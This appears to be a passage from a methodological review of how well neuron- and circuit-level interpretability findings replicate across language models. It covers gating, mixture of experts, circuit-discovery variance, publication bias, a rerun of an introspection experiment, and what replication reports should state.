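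This suggests that gating can make single neurons harder to interpret without changing what the network computes. The evidence is thin because, with five seeds per version, the gap is only about twice its standard error. The gated networks also had fewer neurons (340 against 512) and no bias terms. In larger models, gating doesn't seem to prevent neuron-level findings. Arora and colleagues explained verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which is gated, with a small set of neurons, and matches between OPT and Qwen2.5 followed the usual pattern even though Qwen2.5 is gated.

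Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output vectors of every neuron in 12 gated models. In all 12, the median cosine between the two vectors was positive in early layers and negative at the end, so early neurons tend to strengthen what they detect and late ones tend to weaken it. Without an ungated model for comparison, we can't tell whether gating causes this pattern.

Smithline and Mascioli found a larger effect when they replaced the MLP block with a mixture of experts, in which each token goes to only one of several smaller blocks. They trained models to add 7 to a number, then removed the block's output. Accuracy fell to 12% with an ordinary block but only to 44% with experts, so attention was doing more of the computation in the model with experts. Sending tokens to experts by a fixed random rule gave much the same result, so the shift to attention didn't depend on the model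 learning which expert to use. A neuron found in an ordinary model could therefore be missing from a model with experts because attention heads perform its computation instead, although these one-layer results may not hold in models such as OLMoE.

### Training text and post-training

Controlled evidence about the effect of training text is much scarcer. Earlier studies suggest that it matters, since neurons for a model's main language seem harder to isolate, but the models in those studies also differed in other ways. *TokEval* (2026) describes models better suited to testing this. They have 1.27 billion parameters and come in two versions that differ only in their training data, one focused on natural language and the other on mathematics and code. Matching neurons between the two versions would show whether extra code only adds neurons for code or also changes neurons unrelated to code.

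Post-training is easier to study because developers often publish a model both before and after it. Entropy neurons mostly survive post-training, while Le and Li's language neurons carried over only in part. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version. Changing the prompts altered the circuits they found by similar amounts in both models. This suggests that the two models are about equally hard to measure, but not that they use the same circuits.

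### The same neuron on different text

A neuron's apparent meaning can change with the text used to study it, even within the same model. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT seemed to share a simple theme in one dataset but a different theme in another. They called this an "interpretability illusion" and traced it partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of English. A team that names a neuron using encyclopaedia articles and looks for its counterpart using online questions could therefore mistake a change in text for a failed replication.

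In newer work, the unmatched neuron in Dravid and colleagues' JavaScript test also looked more specific than it was. Researchers can guard against this by changing the form of the input while keeping its content. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) gives three Llama 3 models the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems. The answer became readable from the activations at a consistent layer in all three formats, but this alone doesn't show that the same neurons produced it.

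The method of selecting neurons matters as well. In the 17-model study, it largely determined whether English neurons looked selective.

### How much circuits vary within one model

Researchers have measured this kind of variation most thoroughly for circuits. A typical search scores each connection, or edge, between components by its effect on the answer, combines the scores over many prompts, and keeps the highest-scoring edges. Méloux and colleagues repeated such searches on the same models while changing the prompts or the method. They measured agreement between two circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either.

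Resampling the prompts from the same dataset gave an average index of only 0.56, which means that two circuits of 20 edges each would share about 14 edges. This is partly because an edge's effect differs between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean even with exact measurement, and it often exceeded the mean with the usual gradient-based approximation.

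The choice of method could matter even more. The table shows five of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B for a task in which the model must complete a year so that it is later than a given one. Error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. The numbers in the last column follow from the reported sizes and Jaccard indices.

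| Where the gradient is measured | Scores combined by | Removed edges take | Edges | Error | Edges shared with first circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between two inputs | Sum | Average values | 28 | 0.19 | – |
| Between two inputs | Sum | Values from the altered prompt | 16 | 0.20 | 16 |
| Between two inputs | Median | Values from the altered prompt | 10 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Between two sets of activations | Sum | Values from the altered prompt | 17 | 0.20 | 4 |
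| At one input | Sum | Values from the altered prompt | 23 | 0.20 | 15 |

All five circuits reproduce the model's answers about equally well. Changing only the values that replace the removed edges shrank the circuit from 28 edges to 16 and added no new ones. Then combining scores by their median instead of their sum left at most three edges in common. In this example, the way of combining scores mattered more than the type of ablation. In other cases, such as massive activations and the conflicting evidence about early attention in Qwen, the type of intervention determines the result.

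Some of this variation is avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduced a more accurate way to score edges. With it, circuits from separate samples of prompts agreed at least as well as with the standard method, and often better. But different sentence patterns still gave different circuits. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the patterns fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

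This seems to conflict with the results of Méloux and colleagues, who paraphrased prompts and got a fairly high average index of 0.80. However, they did not paraphrase the agreement sentences, and they combined scores over many prompts, whereas Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a circuit for each sentence. Combining scores can hide differences between the circuits for individual prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows that when a dataset mixes examples that a model handles in different ways, standard searches can merge them into a single circuit. Two teams using different mixtures of prompts could then report different circuits for the same model.

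### Different circuits that do the same thing

Wu, Tonin and Cevher infer from the separate circuits that models use several algorithms for one task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this doesn't follow from low overlap alone. They extracted 75 circuits from five sizes of Pythia for a task that involves copying a token from earlier in the text, with common tokens in some prompts and rare ones in others.

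The circuits' edges varied with token frequency, but edges that appeared only for rare tokens generally helped with common ones too. In every model except the smallest, the edges that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To confirm that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components. The circuits for those rules differed in both structure and function.

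Their results also depended on which connections they kept when testing a circuit. Keeping every outgoing connection from the circuit's components, as many studies do, raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit can therefore seem to replicate because the test includes much of the rest of the model. The underlying difficulty is that several explanations can fit the same evidence, which the 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists among the field's unsolved problems.

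All these measurements concern edges between attention heads and MLP blocks. Searches for neurons often use similar scores, so their results may vary in the same way, but the amount could be quite different. To check, researchers can run each neuron search twice on the same model, using different text each time. A difference between two models is informative only if it is clearly larger than the difference between those two runs.

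### Which models and results get published

The choice of models can also make findings look more general than they are. Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (2025) that each study covers only a sample of models, sometimes just one.

Researchers often choose models for convenience. The study of arithmetic in three formats used only Llama models because their tokenizer gives each number up to 999 a single token, which makes neurons easier to analyse. But differences in how models split numbers into tokens are among the most likely reasons for such a finding to fail elsewhere. Trott chose attention heads that attend to the previous token partly because something so simple would probably appear in every model. Both choices are sensible for a first test, but if most tests are like this, the published success rate will overstate how often findings in general transfer.

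Selective publication could have the same effect. A team that finds nothing in a new model can't easily tell whether the neuron is absent or the search is faulty, which makes the result harder to publish. We can't tell from the literature how many such results exist.

One published failure concerns introspection rather than single neurons. In 2026 Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, added the direction for a concept to the residual stream of Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. To pass, a model had to report the injection immediately, name the concept and remain coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed in about 20% of trials at the best settings.

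An independent researcher reran the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B Instruct with two concepts and five injection strengths. None of the 400 trials passed, with 80 trials at each strength. Weak injections left the text coherent but the concept didn't appear, while strong ones made the model repeat the concept in nonsensical text. No passes in 80 trials would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 4%, so the gap between Llama and Claude is probably not due to chance.

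The cause of the gap is much less clear. The researcher tentatively attributes it to Anthropic's post-training. But the rerun also used a compressed, 8-bit version of Llama, different code for the injections, and only two of the many concepts in the original experiment. Claude's weights aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether the new code reproduces the original result on Claude.

### What a replication report should state

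A replication report should begin with a claim specific enough to be proven wrong. Trott imagines a paper that finds two attention heads for noun phrases in layer 4 of Pythia-14M. To apply that finding to other models, researchers have to specify whether they expect heads with the same function, at the same depth, or emerging at the same stage of training.

Researchers should describe both models fully, including the exact version, size, seed (if known), activation function, position encoding, training text and post-training. They should also show how each tokenizer splits the words or numbers in the test. Baeumel and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting tokenization as routinely as architecture and size.

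A report should state the text and prompts used, the rule for selecting or matching neurons, any cut-off, and the values that replace ablated activations. It should also give results for every model, layer and setting the researchers tried, because the best of many attempts will look good partly by chance.

The report should also state how much the result varies within each model. Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the prompts at least 100 times, and tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index above 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their own average of 0.56 falls below that threshold. Researchers studying neurons could report what share of the selected neurons reappear when they repeat the search with new text.

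To interpret a failed replication, readers need evidence that the same code can detect a known effect, and they need to know the smallest effect the test could reliably have found. Bayat Makou and colleagues provide both. The smallest difference in accuracy that their test had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. When a neuron appears to be missing, researchers could first recover the original in its own model, then look for it in a copy trained from another seed, and report the best match in each model even if it falls below the cut-off. If the neuron is also missing from that copy, researchers can conclude little about another family from its absence there.
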